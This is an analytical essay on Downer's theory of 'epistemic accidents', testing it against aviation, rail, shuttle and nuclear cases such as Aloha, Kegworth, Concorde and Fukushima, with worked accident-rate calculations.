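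But the same memo makes it hard to call the Paris accident epistemic. By 1974 the door had failed once on the ground and once in the air, and a senior engineer had explained in writing what might happen next, so nobody still had good reasons to trust it. The Paris accident looks much more like what Turner called a failure of foresight. The Windsor accident is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the manufacturer believed it had fixed after the 1970 test.

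The DC-10 also shows why recurrence is a poor way to recognise an epistemic accident. A known fault that nobody repairs will cause the same accident again, just as a hidden mistake will.

### Downer's limits, and the problem of blame

Downer thinks that avoidable failures far outnumber epistemic accidents, and that many of them, perhaps most, come from organisational errors. Sociologists should therefore keep studying how organisations go wrong, because a better-run airline will have fewer accidents even if no airline can prevent them all.

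He also denies that all claims to knowledge are equally good. Engineers can be wrong about fatigue even after years of testing, but it doesn't follow that anyone else's opinion is as good as theirs. Without this qualification, his second premise would give a regulator no reason to prefer a tested aircraft to an untested one.

Downer's most serious worry is about blame. If some accidents happen although nobody did anything wrong, a company can claim that its own accident was one of them. Downer admits that people may use the idea this way, and that it will be very difficult to tell which claims are honest, because every epistemic accident looks foreseeable in hindsight. He offers no rule for deciding, but he points out that we don't punish scientists when later research overturns their ideas about cancer, and that Perrow's theory creates the same difficulty and has not ended blame.

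Neither point is very reassuring. A manufacturer saves money by believing that its aircraft needs no redesign, whereas a scientist with a mistaken theory of cancer is usually not selling a product that depends on it. And if blame has continued as before since Perrow, that may be because investigators paid little attention to the theory, not because they found a good way to apply it.

Downer's definition suggests that an investigator should check whether the engineers had good reasons for their belief at the time. If they did not, the excuse fails. Their letters, test results and service reports can help to show which was the case, but a recorded doubt is not enough to decide it. Downer warns against explaining accidents by pointing to unresolved disagreements, because engineers always have some, and nobody would ever fly if we waited until they had none. Applegate's memo is stronger evidence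 than an ordinary doubt because it described a door that had already come off twice.

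## Objections since 2011: was Aloha foreseeable, and does the category explain anything?

Much of the long written record on Aloha counts against Downer. In July 1989 the NTSB told the FAA that the airline had "sufficient information" about lap joint problems to have found and repaired the damage. The NTSB cited Boeing's bulletin, a crack that Aloha had already found in the same joint on another 737, and the fact that Aloha's aircraft were accumulating flights faster than any other airline's, in corrosive air. The FAA's directive also referred to the longer list of joints in the bulletin. Aloha said that its maintenance plan included the 1974 version of the bulletin, in which Boeing had asked for fatigue crack inspections.

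Downer writes that engineers might have acted on the cracks "had they known to look", and that the signs were invisible even to experts looking directly at them. But Boeing had told the engineers to look for cracks and where to look.

This objection is serious, but it conflates three questions: whether people knew that the joints were cracking, whether they knew that small cracks could suddenly join up past the tear straps, and whether a proper inspection would have prevented the accident even if nobody knew the cracks could join up this way.

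### What people knew about the cracks

Boeing, the FAA and Aloha all knew that lap joints cracked. *Boeing 737-200*, the FAA's later review of the accident, calls the joint's history of corrosion and cracking "widely known". Aloha itself made the first report of a crack in 1984, and the NTSB thought it unfortunate that Boeing had not then asked for inspections of every lap joint. Downer's statement that the warning signals were "only visible in retrospect" is therefore wrong about the cracking.

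The claim that Aloha was unforeseeable is much closer to the truth when it concerns what the cracks would do. The FAA says people did not fully understand the implications of the joint's history. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, the design should have limited the damage to about 40 inches, but multiple site damage "was not originally taken into account". The NTSB blamed the airline, yet even it wrote that the cabin crew had faced a "totally unpredicted event".

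A critic could reply with two earlier accidents that the FAA lists beside Aloha. In August 1981 a Boeing 737-200 of Far Eastern Air Transport lost pressure explosively and broke up over Taiwan, probably because of extensive corrosion in its lower fuselage. In August 1985 the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 burst. A faulty repair had let fatigue cracks grow there undetected, which defeated the fail-safe design. Only four of the 524 people on board survived. So by 1987 engineers knew of at least two pressurized structures that had failed disastrously instead of letting the air out safely.

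Engineers could set both cases aside because one aircraft was badly corroded, the other was badly repaired, and neither had failed at a lap joint in the roof. But doing so limited the belief in flapping to sound structures, and Boeing had known since the early 1970s that many of its early lap joints were not sound. The belief was still reasonable, because Boeing's own test of an old fuselage had ended in a safe flap six months before the accident. The evidence for it was nevertheless weaker than Downer suggests when he writes that in each test the aircraft "performed just as calculations predicted".

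### What a proper inspection would have achieved

An inspector only needs to know that a cracked joint needs repair, not that cracks can join suddenly. The NTSB described the damage that can defeat the tear straps as "undetected (but technically detectable)".

Boeing's repair instructions strengthen this point. If inspectors found a fatigue crack, mechanics were to repair it and then replace all the remaining flush rivets in the upper row of that panel joint. The new rivets were oversized, with heads that sat on top of the skin, so fitting them would remove the sharp edge from every hole in the row, including those where nobody had found a crack. Mechanics who followed the instructions would therefore have dealt with multiple site damage even if they did not know about it.

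Even at S-4, Aloha patched two places and did not replace the other rivets. FAA staff said they had meant airlines to replace the rivets along the whole joint, but the directive was worded so loosely that airlines read it differently.

There was probably time to find the cracks. The five that the NTSB measured at S-4 had grown by less than 0.02 inches in 2,624 flights. At that rate a crack would need at least

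0.03 ÷ (0.02 ÷ 2,624) ≈ 3,900 flights

to grow from 0.08 inches, which Aloha's equipment could detect, to 0.11 inches. That is about eight months of the aircraft's flying. The cracks at S-10L must have started earlier or grown faster, and the wreckage that could settle the matter is in the sea. By the last flight, though, a passenger could see the damage from the boarding door.

The main counterargument is that inspectors are unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint has ten cracked holes and an inspector has a 70 per cent chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the inspector will miss all ten only once in about 170,000 inspections. But if one inspection in ten is skipped, or done so badly that it finds nothing, the chance of missing every crack is about one in ten, however many there are. Aloha's check of S-4 in November 1987 looks like one of those bad inspections.

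The FAA lists two design assumptions that proved false at Aloha, one about metal (that a cracked skin would flap open safely) and one about organisations (that airlines would inspect and maintain their aircraft well). Both contributed to the accident, and correcting either might have prevented it. Downer is right that the way the fuselage failed surprised competent engineers, but the accident was avoidable with the knowledge and instructions available in 1987.

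### How much an illustration can support

Downer replies that Aloha only illustrates his thesis. In his 2019 chapter, he extends this reply to every example, saying that critics can dispute each one but the argument does not depend on any of them. In 2010, he had similarly defended Perrow against the complaint that people can always argue about whether an accident was normal. He wrote that a normal accident is an "Ideal Kind", a pure type that helps us think about real accidents even if none matches it perfectly.

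This works for the claim that epistemic accidents exist, but not for Downer's other claims, that such accidents tend to recur, happen more often in innovative systems and teach engineers a great deal. These are generalisations about real accidents, and no argument about the limits of knowledge can establish them. In the 2010 paper, the evidence for recurrence consists mainly of the Comet and a prediction about what would have happened if Aloha's 737 had disappeared into the ocean. If the examples are only illustrations, there is very little evidence for the generalisations.

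Elsewhere in the same paper, Downer makes a stronger claim about Aloha, that it "both requires and exemplifies" a new category. An accident that a proper inspection would probably have prevented may exemplify a false engineering belief, but it doesn't require a new category of unavoidable accident.

### From unforeseeable to unavoidable

Most published criticism in this area concerns Perrow. Le Coze (2015) reports in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that critics have shown the technological determinism of *Normal Accidents* to be too restricted to account for the social nature of accidents. He finds a second message in the book that may be more valuable, and the first chapter of his *Post Normal Accident* (Le Coze, 2020) is titled "One Book, Two Theses". Leveson and colleagues criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for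 narrow definitions and ambiguous key concepts.

Part of Le Coze's point about Perrow also applies to Downer. Downer describes both normal and epistemic accidents as "extra-social" explanations of disaster, but at Aloha the false belief about tear straps mattered only because an airline, its regulator and a manufacturer had between them left a joint uninspected.

Downer's reasoning has a gap that these criticisms don't address. He reasons that if nobody could have foreseen an accident, nobody could have avoided it. He argues that no procedure can infallibly tell errors from non-errors, so every procedure will miss some false beliefs. But it doesn't follow that any one false belief would escape every procedure. One safeguard may catch what another misses, and a safeguard can work even if nobody understands the danger.

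Boeing had already shown this with the 737. In 1972, sixteen years before the Aloha accident, it redesigned the lap joints because the adhesive was causing problems. Nobody expected small cracks to join up and tear off a roof, but the new joint removed the weak bond that caused the trouble at Aloha.

Safety margins can work in the same way. In aluminium, the distance a fatigue crack grows on each flight rises roughly with the third power of the stress, or faster. Doubling the thickness of a skin halves the stress, which cuts the rate of growth to about

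(1/2)³ = 1/8

of what it was. This helps whether or not the designer knows where the cracks will start or what they will do when they meet. The cost is weight.

A rule that airlines must retire aircraft at their design life would also have prevented the accident. Aloha's aircraft had made almost 15,000 more flights than Boeing had designed it for, so the rule would have grounded it about three years before the accident, without anyone having to know why old fuselages are dangerous. There were good commercial reasons not to have such a rule, and Boeing's fatigue test to 150,000 cycles seemed to make it unnecessary. Even so, the lack of a rule makes the accident partly the result of a choice about cost.

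Downer could answer that safeguards depend on beliefs too. When Boeing stiffened the tail of the 707, it unintentionally put more load on the fasteners inside, and the tail of one aircraft later came off at Lusaka. Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Such errors are a good reason to expect that some accidents will get past every safeguard in use at the time, but they do not show that a particular accident had to happen. An investigator should check what margins, inspections and operating limits were available before calling an accident unavoidable.

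### How many there are, and how anyone would know

Safeguards also affect how common epistemic accidents are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that fifty designs rest on 50,000 well-supported beliefs, of which five are false. If each false belief has a one in ten chance of getting past all the safeguards and causing an accident, we should expect an average of 0.5 epistemic accidents across all fifty designs. If the chance is one in a hundred, we should expect 0.05. We can't tell from Downer's argument which figure is closer to the truth, so epistemic accidents could be a major cause of disasters or a very rare one.

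The later history of widespread fatigue damage gives a little evidence. When the FAA proposed its general rule in 2006, some operators and aviation organisations objected that safety did not justify it, since Aloha was the last major American accident attributed to such damage (Flight Safety Foundation, 2011). The Foundation also reports that the FAA discussed about a dozen cases since 1988, including cracks along a 737 lap joint in July 2003, and had issued about 100 directives on the problem. So fatigue kept surprising people, but in the United States somebody usually found the damage before it killed anyone.

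This does not show that false beliefs are usually harmless, because after 1988 airlines and regulators were looking for this particular kind of damage. A better test would be a belief that nobody yet doubts, but there is no obvious way to count such beliefs.

Hindsight makes epistemic accidents even harder to count. After an accident, a critic can nearly always find a memo, a report or a near miss that looks like a warning, and a defender of Downer can always answer that it didn't stand out at the time. Finding more documents can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how to read them.

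*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies a related problem in Perrow's theory. Some of the theory's assumptions may make it impossible to disprove, including the assumption that a record without normal accidents never rules out a future one. The same is true of epistemic accidents. The design of an aircraft that has flown safely for forty years may still depend on a false belief, and even if the aircraft never fails, its makers may have been lucky.

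But the category "epistemic accident" has some content, because Downer does not apply it to every accident. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributed the January 2024 blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 to a "simple and preventable" error in manufacturing or maintenance.

Researchers could also test particular claims of unforeseeability by giving engineers the service reports on several aircraft types up to a certain date, with names removed, and asking which type would have a serious failure and where. Downer's claim that warnings look like ordinary noise would gain support if the engineers did no better than chance, and lose support if they reliably picked the right joint on the right aircraft.

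The FAA came close to running this test in 1987, when it had to choose which lap joints to inspect. Its experts used the available statistics and picked S-4, but S-10L failed, which slightly supports Downer's argument. However, Boeing had wanted airlines to inspect all the lap joints, and S-10 was already on the list of those that had cracked in service. Nobody could have said which joint would fail first, but airlines didn't need to know that to inspect them all.

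### Kegworth

The Kegworth accident is a better example than Aloha of a false belief that nobody had good reason to doubt. On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The pilots felt heavy vibration, smelled smoke and shut down the right engine. The shaking eased, which seemed to confirm their choice. The damaged left engine then failed as they approached East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

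The blade had broken from metal fatigue. The engine was a more powerful version of an established design, and at high power and high altitude its fan blades could vibrate in a way that the ground tests had not shown. In June 1989 blades broke on two more 737-400s within three days, and both aircraft landed safely. Further testing identified the vibration, and the manufacturer modified the engine.

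The engine failures fit Downer's account very well. The test differed from real use in an important way, a modest innovation had made earlier experience less relevant, the failure recurred, and engineers learned something that protected every similar engine.

The engine failure alone does not explain the crash. A 737 can fly on one engine, as the two later flights showed, and the people at Kegworth died because the pilots also shut down the working engine. The captain had judged where the smoke was coming from by what he knew of the air conditioning on older 737s, but the newer aircraft was different. In Perrow's terms, a mechanical failure combined with an operator mistake, and either alone would probably have been survivable. Calling the whole accident either epistemic or pilot error would hide this combination.

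### The Sydney rail accident

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train derailed at high speed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. The driver had apparently suffered a heart attack. The train had a "deadman" pedal, which the driver had to hold in position with a foot. If he collapsed, the pedal was supposed to move and apply the brakes. The pedal did not move, apparently because the weight of his legs held it in place.

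Kenny's *Blaming Deadmen* (2014) uses the accident and the public inquiry that followed to extend Downer's argument. Kenny says that inquiries usually blame a technical malfunction, an organisational failure, or both, and often miss a third kind of cause, the limits of knowledge. This makes them less able to bring about useful change.

The pedal makes this plausible. It need not have been broken. A mechanic who tested it by lifting a foot would have found that it worked. The false belief was that an unconscious driver would release it. But whether that belief was well founded depends on what the railway knew about heavier drivers and whether anyone had tried the pedal with a limp leg resting on it. That experiment is cheap, quick and safe, unlike testing hundreds of aircraft for decades. If nobody had tried it, the failure looks more like an ordinary gap in testing than an epistemic accident.

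Kenny's claim about inquiries is separate, and more useful. Investigators can ask which assumption failed without first deciding whether anybody is to blame. Engineers have used the idea this way. In an email discussion of a battery fire on a Boeing 787, Squair (2014), an Australian engineer, mentioned Downer's term and called assumptions the "epistemic equivalent of whoopy cushions in engineering". He noted that the NTSB had stressed the need to make assumptions explicit.

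### Challenger and the soil bacterium

Downer argues that engineers could not have known before the Challenger accident that the damage to the booster seals was more serious than the shuttle's many other departures from prediction. This is believable for the earlier flights, but much harder to accept for the night before the January 1986 launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting that night because they were worried about these seals in particular, and about the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and hot gas had got past a seal on that flight. Managers at the company overruled the engineers after NASA objected.

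The engineers could not prove that cold was the problem, since gas had also got past a seal on a much warmer flight. Downer is right that their doubts seem more decisive now than they did then. But the engineers had identified the seals and the cold as the danger, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Nobody had good evidence that the seals would work at the temperatures forecast, so the launch did not depend on a well-founded belief that turned out to be false.

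A more basic problem with the case of the modified soil bacterium is that no accident happened. In 2001 Elaine Ingham told a New Zealand royal commission that the US Environmental Protection Agency had missed the danger and approved field trials, and that the bacterium might have spread around the world. A group of scientists replied that the agency had never formally approved trials, that one of her citations was wrong, and that her testimony went beyond the published evidence. Ingham withdrew the claim about approval, corrected the citation and accepted that her fears went beyond what she had observed.

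Downer thinks the concern was still reasonable. The agency's methods suited chemicals better than living things, and he says its other required tests would not have revealed the danger either. He concludes only that a disaster was "at least plausible". That is a fair judgement of the risk, but a plausible disaster can't show that real accidents happen this way. The Oregon researchers also found the problem in two weeks using live soil and wheat, so ordinary science could easily detect it. Downer uses the case to show how such errors teach regulators to improve their tests, but he admits in a footnote to the preprint that he did not know whether the agency had changed its own.

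### When to call an accident epistemic

These cases suggest four requirements, which are stricter than Downer's definition:

1. **An investigator can state the false belief and show that it mattered.** "Engineers did not fully understand fatigue" is too vague. "A long crack in the skin will turn at a tear strap" is specific enough to check.
2. **Documents from before the accident show good grounds for the belief.** These should include tests or service experience under conditions that people had reason to think were similar. General doubts don't count against the belief, but a specific warning about the same part under the same conditions does. Because a company can use the label to escape blame, it should have to produce the documents.
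3. **Reasonable precautions available at the time would not have prevented the accident.** If an ordinary inspection, a known repair or a short delay would have been enough, the failure may have surprised engineers, but the accident was avoidable.
4. **Engineers had to change the belief afterwards.** If they only had to start following rules they already had, they learned nothing new about the machine.

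The third requirement excludes the most cases:

| Case | False belief | Good grounds beforehand? | Avoidable without new knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha, 1988 | Cracked skin will flap open safely | Mostly | Yes, by inspecting and repairing S-10L |
| Kegworth, the engine failures | Ground tests cover the blades' vibration in flight | Yes | Probably not |
| Kegworth, the crash | The right engine is the damaged one | Partly | Yes, by shutting down the left engine |
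| Waterfall, 2003 | An unconscious driver will release the pedal | Depends on what the railway had tested | Probably, with a second safeguard |
| Challenger, 1986 | The seals will hold in the cold | No | Yes, by waiting |
| Soil bacterium | Tests in sterile soil are a good guide to live soil | Partly | No accident occurred |

Only the engine failures at Kegworth come close to meeting all four requirements, and two of the three aircraft landed safely.

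## Why jetliners succeed and reactors may not: the argument extended, 2011 to 2017

Airliners are very safe, but Downer's argument seems to imply that they shouldn't be. If no feasible test can show that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, the FAA has no sound way to approve a new airliner, and engineers who rely on the same tests should keep building airliners that crash. Downer called this conflict the aviation paradox and tried to resolve it in his 2017 article, which he wrote with nuclear power in mind. The article begins with a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told a forum that the engineering and management behind safe air travel would also work for reactors.

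Downer says that the record of airliners easily fits the FAA's calculations, but he doesn't work through the comparison. A rough version is possible with the figures in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004), which covers large Western-built jets. From 1994 to 2003 these jets made about 169 million departures and suffered 186 hull losses, meaning that the aircraft was missing or damaged beyond economic repair. Investigators had settled the main cause of 136. They blamed the crew for 84 and the aircraft itself for 19. If the aircraft was to blame for the same share of the rest, it caused about 26 of the 186. The flights lasted very roughly 300 million hours in total, which gives

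26 ÷ 300,000,000 ≈ 87 losses per billion hours

The FAA allows each critical system one failure per billion hours, so an airliner with 100 such systems is allowed about 100 losses per billion hours from all of them combined. The close match is partly luck, since 100 is only a plausible guess, but the FAA's calculations clearly aren't wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### How regulators get round the limits of tests

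Downer answers that the FAA judges a new airliner by how earlier ones have performed, and does not really rely on tests and models as its paperwork suggests. It checks that the changes in the new airliner will not make it worse, then assumes that it will be about as reliable as the earlier ones. An army judges a rifle in much the same way, by how often that rifle has failed. This works for airliners because of three things that support one another.

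Service experience is the record of how a technology has performed in use. Manufacturers sell thousands of near-identical airliners, and airlines often fly them for more than 20 hours a day, so even rare failures show up. Suppose a false belief about a fuselage causes one accident in ten million flights. A fleet making five million flights a year would expose the mistake about once every two years, while one making 3,000 flights a year would take more than 3,000 years.

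Design stability is the industry's practice of changing its designs so little that this record stays relevant. According to Downer, manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years.

The third support is recursive practice, Edward Constant's term for repeatedly investigating failures and applying the lessons to later designs and tests. Investigators may spend years searching the ocean floor for wreckage, and Boeing records what it learns from aircraft in service in an internal volume, *Design Objectives and Criteria*. Airlines also learn from flights that nearly went wrong, the subject of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, which Downer (2017) recommends in *Book Review*.

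Without design stability, a long service record describes a different machine from the one the regulator has to approve. Recursive practice depends on both design stability and extensive service. Rare mistakes come to light only after a great many flights, and the lessons may be very specific, such as how one pattern of rivets behaves in salt air, which is no help with a later aircraft that has no rivets.

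Predicting a crash rate, however, requires only service experience and design stability. If an airliner has crashed twice in every million flights and its successor is nearly identical, the successor will probably crash at about the same rate. The prediction would be accurate even if nobody had learned anything from the crashes. Recursive practice becomes necessary only when engineers want to lower the rate, because somebody then has to find out why the aircraft crashed.

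The history of the 737 fits this account. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 1.76 hull losses per million departures for the original 737-100 and -200, 0.88 for the -300 to -500, and less than 0.2 for the -600 to -900. The 737 MAX, which came next, did worse. Better design does not explain all of the earlier improvement, because pilot training, navigation and airports also improved over the same decades.

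Downer's explanation has a weak point. A regulator who relies on design stability has to judge whether a change is small, which brings back the problem of relevance. The question is now whether the old aircraft resembles the new one, rather than whether a test resembles real use. Boeing's stiffer skin for the 707's tail and the more powerful engine that failed at Kegworth both looked like small changes. Downer concedes in a note that modest innovations sometimes prove fateful, but reasonably says that they are still much easier to manage than an entirely new technology. Design stability leaves engineers with fewer untested beliefs, but they still don't know which of those beliefs are false.

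### Composites and fly-by-wire

Downer's main evidence for design stability is how long jetliner manufacturers waited to adopt two inventions, fly-by-wire and composites. With fly-by-wire, the pilot's controls send electronic signals to the control surfaces instead of moving them through cables and rods. Composites are materials such as carbon fibre set in resin. Both save weight and therefore fuel, which airlines want, yet manufacturers held back until air forces had used both for decades. Air forces accept more risk in exchange for better performance, so their use of new technology unintentionally tests it for airlines.

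The later use of composites looks less cautious. According to MIT Technology Review, they made up 12 per cent of the structure of Boeing's 777 and were to make up 50 per cent of its next jet, the 787 Dreamliner. The 787 was the first airliner with a fuselage tube and wings made of composites.

Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi studied this change in *Radical innovation in scaling up* (2016) and found, as Downer reports, that many aviation engineers considered the Dreamliner's move to composites radical. In an earlier paper, *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton 2015), they had agreed with Downer that long-range airliners had changed only incrementally in fifty years. But they argued that an innovation can look mature to one group and immature to another, so researchers shouldn't decide in advance which innovations are radical.

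Downer replies that the engineers' opinion doesn't settle how innovative the change was. If anything, it shows how conservative the industry is, since its engineers find even this change radical. This reply is too convenient, because nothing the engineers said could have counted against him. If they had called composites routine, he could have cited that as evidence that the change was small.

A better measure would be how much of the old service record still applies. Much of what engineers learned from Aloha concerned cracks running between rivet holes in thin aluminium, and a composite fuselage doesn't fail in that way. Experience with air force fighters is also a limited guide, because a fighter doesn't go through several pressure cycles a day for decades with a cabin full of passengers. In 2010 Downer himself had called new composites risky, and by that standard the 787 is a substantial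 departure from design stability.

The 787 has nevertheless done well so far. Boeing lists no 787 hull losses through 2025, although its count excludes the Air India aircraft that crashed that June, because the cause was still undetermined. Either engineers learned more from decades of military use and testing than Downer's theory would suggest, or it is too early to tell. The first 787s entered service in 2011, so none has yet reached the age of Aloha's 737.

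### What one Concorde crash can show

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that abandoned design stability altogether. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of any airliner today. Almost everything about its design followed from that speed, including its triangular wings, a nose that drooped so that the pilots could see the runway, heat-resistant alloys, and a cabin that had to hold its pressure at unusually high altitudes. Only 14 entered service, and one crashed in 27 years, on take-off from Paris in July 2000.

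Concorde crashed once in 27 years, but Downer points out that it made only about 50,000 flights in that time. He concludes that it was an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

Downer says that the 737 made 232 million flights over the same period as Concorde. That can't be right, and the true figure is probably about half as large. Boeing counts only 430 million departures by all Western-built jets from 1959 to 2003. The loss rates it gives for the 737-100 to -500 imply about 100 million flights, and the newer versions had not flown enough by then to make up the difference. Boeing gives Concorde 11.36 hull losses per million departures, and one loss at that rate implies about 88,000 flights. Downer's basic point therefore still holds, because 737s made roughly a thousand flights for each one by Concorde.

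A single crash says little about the underlying rate, however. The last column below gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that the record does not rule out:

| | Flights | Losses per million flights | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, using Downer's count | 50,000 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| Concorde, using Boeing's rate | 88,000 | 11.4 | 0.3 to 63 |
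| All Western-built jets, 1959 to 2003 | 430 million | 1.65 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

Both Concorde intervals include the rate for ordinary jets. If Concorde had been exactly as safe as the average jet, we should have expected

88,000 × 1.65 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.145

losses in its whole career. The chance of at least one would then have been 1 − e^(−0.145), or about one in seven. That is unlucky but not remarkable. On the morning of the crash, Concorde had a perfect record, and by the evening it had one of the worst in Boeing's table.

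The crash is still some evidence, because it was about three times as likely if Concorde's true rate was 11.4 per million as if it was 1.65. Concorde's only rival, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights and had two crashes, neither of them on a passenger flight. These records point in the direction Downer expects, but they are far too short to establish that Concorde was ten times as dangerous.

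Downer has better evidence in a footnote. After the crash, regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate and grounded the fleet for more than a year while engineers modified it. He adds that housing the engines together, which the rules forbid on other airliners, contributed to the crash. But if the rules already forbade it, people knew it was dangerous. Downer himself thinks Concorde would probably not have been approved without Britain and France's political investment in it. In the case of the engines, the fault lay in a decision to accept a known risk, and better knowledge would not have changed that decision.

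### How often reactors melt down

Before 2011 there were roughly 400 working power reactors in the world, and they differed far more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water for cooling, while others use boiling water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore has little service experience to draw on, and much of it concerns other designs. Downer argues that the NRC has to work out the reliability of a new design from tests and models, which the FAA only appears to do.

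The method dates from the 1970s. A 1957 American study had considered what a major reactor accident would do to the public. The 1975 study known as WASH-1400 instead combined the failure rates of individual parts to calculate how likely such an accident was. The calculated probability was so low that planners could largely ignore the consequences. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013) notes that a review group sponsored by the NRC itself complained in 1978 that such studies did not emphasise their uncertainties enough. Regulators kept using the method. Before 2011, a common estimate was one severe accident per 100,000 years of operation for each existing reactor. Areva, a French manufacturer, put the figure for its new EPR design at one in 1.6 million years.

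Nobody can confirm such figures from a record of accident-free operation. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, regulators would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take 400 reactors 750 years.

It is much easier to show that a calculated rate is too low, because accidents quickly reveal the error. Downer cites two estimates of the actual rate of serious meltdowns. M. V. Ramana put it at about one in 3,000 reactor-years, and Taebi and colleagues put it between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600, depending on what counts as an accident and whether Fukushima's three melted reactors count separately. These rates are about 28 to 77 times as high as one in 100,000.

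This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Concorde. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the end of 2011. At one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents was

14,500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.145

By coincidence, Concorde would have had the same expected number of losses if it had been an average jet. It had one. The reactors had three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), even counting Fukushima only once because a single tsunami caused all its meltdowns. With that expected number, the chance of three or more accidents is about one in 2,000.

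Two objections can weaken this result. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Western regulators never approved, and without it, the chance of the two remaining accidents rises to about one in 100. Older plants also had higher calculated accident rates than newer ones, and if the right figure for the whole period was one in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents was about 4 per cent. The record still makes an average of one in 100,000 very hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that every reactor is less safe than its makers calculated.

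The estimates Downer cites date from soon after Fukushima. Another fifteen years of about 400 reactors running without a meltdown would add roughly 6,000 reactor-years and lower the range to between one in 1,800 and one in 5,100, still at least about 20 times the calculated rate.

Nuclear experts often object that an accident at one kind of reactor is little evidence about other kinds. Downer replies that, if so, the same applies to accident-free years, which leaves almost no service record to support any claim about safety.

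His claim that reactor engineers can learn little is less convincing. Meltdowns are rare, but lesser failures are common, and reports of them can support recursive practice as reports of near misses do in aviation. Such reports had revealed the problem behind the Three Mile Island accident before it happened, but the manufacturer and the regulator failed to act on them.

### Was Fukushima an epistemic accident?

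On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's government later reported that the tsunami, not the earthquake, had cut off power to the cooling systems. Three reactor cores melted.

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer cites Fukushima when explaining the idea of an epistemic accident. He points to two false assumptions in the plant's safety assessment, one about the size of the tsunami it would have to survive and the other that its backup generators would fail independently. The same flood could reach many of the generators, which made a common-cause failure possible. The two errors made each other worse, because the generators' shared weakness mattered only if a wave got over the defences.

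Whether these beliefs were well founded depends on the date. Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov (2011), in *Fukushima*, judged the defences designed in the 1960s arguably just about acceptable, given what scientists knew then. But between the 1970s and 2011, researchers found new evidence that a large earthquake and tsunami were likely. According to the paper, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), ignored it. Downer's own 2013 article notes that experts had repeatedly warned of the danger, and that the earthquake was only the fourth largest in a century.

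The design may have begun as an honest mistake, but the accident came decades later, when the grounds for the belief had gone. That makes it a failure of foresight in Turner's sense. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) reports that the official inquiry and an independent one both blamed human failings. Downer could answer that seismologists always disagree, and that the correct warning stands out only in hindsight. But TEPCO could have protected some of the generators against a wide range of waves by putting them on higher ground, without first settling how high the next wave would be.

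Fukushima also exposes a gap in Downer's definition, which depends on whether engineers had good reasons for a belief "before" the event. An airliner may fly for 30 years and a reactor may run for 40 or more, and the evidence can change in that time. A company that once had good reasons for a belief has to keep checking that it still does.

### Disowning Fukushima

Downer's case against nuclear risk calculations does not require Fukushima to be an epistemic accident. The calculations were wrong whether the cause was ignorance or negligence. *Disowning Fukushima* asks why people went on trusting such calculations afterwards, and finds four defences in what officials, experts and journalists said:

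| Defence | What its users say | Downer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | The plant did what its designers intended, but the wave was larger than they had planned for | Choosing what to plan for is part of the assessment |
| Relevance | It was an old reactor, or a Japanese problem | The reactors were an American design, and regulators had repeatedly reassessed the type and called it safe |
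| Compliance | The calculations were sound, but people broke the rules | People always break some rules, so an assessment must allow for it |
| Redemption | Experts have found the errors and corrected them | Nobody knows how many errors remain |

The American Nuclear Society used the interpretive defence when it suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of the disaster. Downer rejects this argument. If a plant's designers assume that no flood will exceed ten metres, a twenty-metre flood shows that the assumption was wrong, however well they did the rest of the calculation.

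The relevance defence is stronger, since tsunamis don't threaten inland reactors, but the underlying fault was more general. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), also by Downer, cites a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency that the plant had too few layers of protection against tsunamis, a weakness not limited to that type of reactor. At least 23 plants in the United States were using the same design when Fukushima failed.

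James Acton and Mark Hibbs made a strong case for the compliance defence in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They concluded that the accident was preventable and that it revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. This explanation of the accident agrees well with the seismological evidence, but it doesn't justify the calculated rate. If one plant in every few hundred has an operator that ignores warnings, the public runs that risk too, and a calculation that leaves it out gives a rate that is too low.

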